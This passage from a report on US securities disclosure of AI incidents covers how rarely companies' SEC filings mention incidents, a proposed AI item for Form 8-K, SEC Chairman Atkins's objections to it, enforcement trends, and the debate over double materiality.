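| Warned of this type of risk | Dropped the warning | 7 | 0.4% |
| No warning | Still nothing | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure rates depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include wrong answers, unreliable products and successful attacks, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the difference. The Gemini reply that told a student to die counts as covered because Alphabet had warned about harmful AI content. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites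 by 60–80%, and no Alphabet filing mentioned that type of risk.

Chance does not explain the gap. Randomly shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year raised the share of social harms that matched an earlier warning from 1% in the real data to 29%.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the coding. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, it agreed closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the matching rule is loose. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made up answers. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample relied on sentences that general, so the 50% of incidents with some coverage is a high estimate of how much investors learned.

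Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, in their own filings. This is close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found. The two results are not fully independent, since both groups used the AI Incident Database and the same few technology companies dominate both samples.

Those samples also leave out the companies where an AI incident is most likely to be material. OpenAI is private, and Anthropic and SpaceX listed their shares too late to be included. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

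### More warnings, but mostly general ones

Warnings about AI have become far more common. In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as a material risk in their annual reports. By 2025 the figure was 72%, according to a business research group that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* similarly counts 380 companies in the index that added or expanded AI warnings in 2025. At least 100 mentioned bias, and two in five mentioned cyber threats from AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that every industry in the index had AI disclosures by 2024.

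Companies seldom add these warnings because something has gone wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company disclosed a type of AI risk for the first time, and only 6% came within a year of the company's own incident of that type. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season after ChatGPT had been available for a full year. In 88% of cases where a company had already warned of a risk that then occurred, it left the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its risk factors without saying that the risk had already occurred.

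As such warnings spread, the share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The number of incidents involving undisclosed risks stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while the number involving risks disclosed at least in part rose. Investors can therefore learn from filings that chatbots sometimes produce harmful content, but not how often a particular company's chatbot has done so.

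Form 8-K has not filled the gap. Strauss and colleagues, whose proposal for AI incident reports was published by the Social Science Research Council, counted 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most announced deals or financial results. An AI model classified two-thirds of the filings with enough text as positive in tone. Even the negative ones may not concern incidents, since a disappointing quarter would also count as negative. The largest companies rarely used the form for AI news. Amazon filed 14 such reports in almost three years, Microsoft ten and Alphabet nine.

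### Three explanations for the silence

Little about AI incidents appears in filings, but both papers warn that their results do not show that any company broke the law. A database entry does not make an incident material, and a company may have had no duty to report even a material one. The company may also have discussed the incident on an earnings call or in a blog post, which neither paper searched.

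**Most of the undisclosed incidents were probably immaterial.** A single offensive answer or biased image seldom costs a company much, and the few incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla found in filings had mostly led to large charges or legal proceedings. They could not establish whether companies were more likely to disclose more harmful incidents, because seven cases are too few. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious.

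**The same loss is less likely to be material at a larger company.** At Alphabet, a loss in 2024 would have had to reach about $6 billion to meet the 5% rule of thumb. Even if all 86 of its incidents in the smaller sample had happened that year, they would have had to cost an average of $70 million each to reach that total. The evidence from other companies is less clear. The five companies with the most incidents made specific disclosures about 1.2% of them, and the other 16 about 7.5%. But three of the four disclosures in the second group came from General Motors, which is also a large company.

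Whether a company has disclosed a risk may depend more on how much its business relies on the product than on the company's size. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents, many of them crashes involving driver assistance. Amazon had done so for 5% of its 150 incidents and Apple for 17% of its 72, although Alphabet and Meta, which are also very large, had done so for more than 40%.

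**Companies may have withheld material facts**, as Facebook allegedly did about misused data and Google about the flaw in Google+. Incident databases are unlikely to show this because they rely on news reports, so they contain few failures that companies have kept secret. The flaw in Google+ would have been missing from any such database until a newspaper revealed it. The two studies therefore provide almost no evidence about unpublished safety-evaluation findings, the area where investors know least when a company stays silent.

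To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each undisclosed incident cost. Suppose they knew the cost of three such incidents at the example company.

| Cost of the incident | Share of annual pre-tax income | Most likely explanation for silence | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01% | Immaterial at almost any listed company | Whether the incident revealed a larger problem |
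| $200 million | 2.5% | Diluted, since it would be twice the annual income of a developer that earns $100 million | Whether smaller companies disclose similar incidents |
| $1.2 billion | 15% | Possibly withheld | What managers knew, and when the company had a duty to speak |

Some of this information is public, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices. Share prices would help least with the largest companies, because ordinary daily movements can hide a loss of several billion dollars. Refunds and lost customers usually appear only in a company's own records, which become available mainly through SEC investigations and through lawsuits that get past the first stage. Confidential reports to state safety regulators could also help, because they include incidents that never reached the press. The SEC can demand copies, but independent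 researchers will see only anonymised summaries.

### A proposal for an AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues believe investors lack information they need. They want the SEC to publish guidance on which AI incidents can be material and then add an AI item to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cybersecurity. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, a serious outage, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Companies would have to report a change to a model only if it meaningfully affected the business.

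The proposal would also require each 10-K to include a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests its systems, and which outside suppliers it relies on. This requirement would cover the large technology companies that rarely file 8-Ks about AI. To cover OpenAI, the proposal would make it harder for private companies to raise large sums without reporting to the SEC, for example by capping certain private fundraising at $1 billion over a company's lifetime.

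A company must currently report a material loss quickly if hackers caused it, but not if a model's bad answers caused an equal loss. The proposed new 8-K item would set the same deadline for both.

The item would do much less to increase the number of incidents investors hear about, because it would still cover only material ones. If most of the 300 incidents that companies left out were immaterial, most would still go undisclosed. Zillow also reported its losses under existing 8-K items. The main benefits would be faster disclosure and a single place to find it.

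Strauss and colleagues sometimes describe the test as a "material" effect and sometimes as a "meaningful" one. If the SEC adopted "meaningful" and courts read it as a lower standard, companies might have to report failures like the example company's $60 million billing fault, which is probably immaterial under current law.

### Atkins's case against new AI rules

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee approved a non-binding recommendation on AI disclosure. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), the committee wanted companies, in a preliminary version, to define AI, report how they use it and explain how their boards oversee it. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025).

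The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, disagreed. "I believe that investors can rely on our current principles-based rules", he said (quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*). In a speech two days earlier, he had argued that the SEC must root its requirements in "financial materiality" (The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines*, 2025). He also complained that interest groups, politicians and sometimes the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure for social and political ends (PLI's *Chairman Atkins’ Speech*).

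He developed the argument on 4 March 2026 at a government roundtable on AI, which Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) describes. He said that if every new technology brings new disclosure items, "a morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate" (quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*). The remark closely resembles Justice Marshall's warning in *TSC* about an avalanche of trivial information.

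Atkins's fear is reasonable if a rule requires companies to report every incident. It applies less to Strauss and colleagues, who also start from materiality and quote Atkins in support. They disagree with him mainly about whether existing rules already produce the right disclosures. They have the better argument on timing, because investors may have to wait for the next periodic report to learn of a material model failure. That delay would grow if the SEC let companies report every six months.

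Atkins has a stronger objection to separate rules for each technology. A failed software update can cost a company as much as a failed model, and investors have no obvious reason to hear about one sooner than the other. The SEC could meet this objection by adding an 8-K item for any material operational failure, whatever technology caused it.

### What the cybersecurity rule suggests

The 2023 cybersecurity rule is the nearest available test of an AI item. Strauss and colleagues write that, together with strong enforcement, it "seems to have worked". They say companies now report cyber incidents faster and more comparably, and seem to spend more on cybersecurity. But they give no before-and-after figures, so this is largely their judgement.

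Companies that fear missing the deadline for reporting a cybersecurity incident have a reason to file too early. In 2024, SEC staff had to steer companies toward a voluntary item for incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed. A voluntary item would also work for such AI incidents. Five financial trade associations want the SEC to rescind the mandatory cybersecurity item.

The SEC's 2011 guidance on cyber risks shows how the first half of the proposal could go wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' cyber warnings were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the guidance, because companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. AI risk factors already show signs of the same problem. Guidance that listed more AI risks to mention could make it worse, whereas guidance on when a particular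 incident becomes material would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate.

AI incidents are also harder to define than cyber breaches, which, as Chincholikar and Chawla point out, usually have clearer limits. After a breach, companies can often count the people affected and the cost of repairs. An AI failure may involve the model's developer, the company that built a product on it and the platform where people used it. Suppose a bank uses the example company's model to assess borrowers, and the model wrongly rejects thousands of them. The loss might be material to the bank but not to the developer, and neither may know at first whether the model or the bank's own software was at fault. A four-day deadline that starts when a company decides the incident is material would at least give each company time to find out what it had lost.

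### Whether the SEC would enforce a new rule

If strong enforcement helped make the cybersecurity rule work, an AI rule would need it too. In fiscal 2024, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, it brought 348 and obtained about $1.1 billion (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). Alvarez & Marsal's *Securities Enforcement in Transition* counts only a handful of actions against public companies in the first half of fiscal 2026, roughly 80% below the historical average.

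The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases, and WilmerHale expects them to do more. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has singled out AI. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he told Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. If companies fail to do so, he said, "enforcement will be present". He says in Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* that his staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

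A disclosure committee should take these remarks seriously but not infer too much from them. Woodcock spoke to Prentice while investors were worried about an AI bubble and circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another's purchases. He did not mention chatbot failures or safety tests. The SEC may therefore turn to companies that exaggerate demand for AI before those that stay silent about an incident.

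### Whether harm to the public should count

Allmendinger and colleagues would change the standard to double materiality, under which a company discloses the harm it does to other people as well as the risks to its own finances. The European Union uses this approach for companies' sustainability reports. Supporters of the purely financial test reply that serious harm eventually costs a company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, and so affects investors anyway.

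The results for social harms count against that reply. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, and companies disclosed those risks more often than social harms, though still in fewer than half of cases. No particular person can sue over a social harm such as a slow decline in the quality of public information. Where filings did cover a failure of an AI system, the relevant passages often mentioned only harm to the company (245 of 383 incidents).

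Public disclosure can also make companies behave better. Allmendinger and colleagues point to American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mine operators can count injuries, but estimating how far a search engine has damaged press freedom would require judgements on which the company, its critics and a court might all differ. Under securities law, a wrong estimate could lead to a lawsuit. Double materiality does not guarantee useful information about AI either, since none of the ten topics in the EU's reporting standards is specifically about AI.

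Atkins would clearly reject the idea, and the SEC is very unlikely to adopt it under its present leadership. The public could get the information in other ways. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national database of AI incidents like those the government already keeps for aviation and medical devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Such a database would suit the purpose better than Form 10-K because it could include private companies and incidents that cost the AI's makers nothing.

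Governments can also turn public harm into a financial risk by fining the companies responsible. The European Commission can fine a very large online platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For the example company, that would be $2.4 billion, or 30% of its annual pre-tax income, and investors would need to know if there were a realistic chance of such a fine. Actual fines may be far smaller. The Commission fined X and related parties about $140 million, which would be 1.75% of the example company's annual pre-tax income and might well be immaterial.
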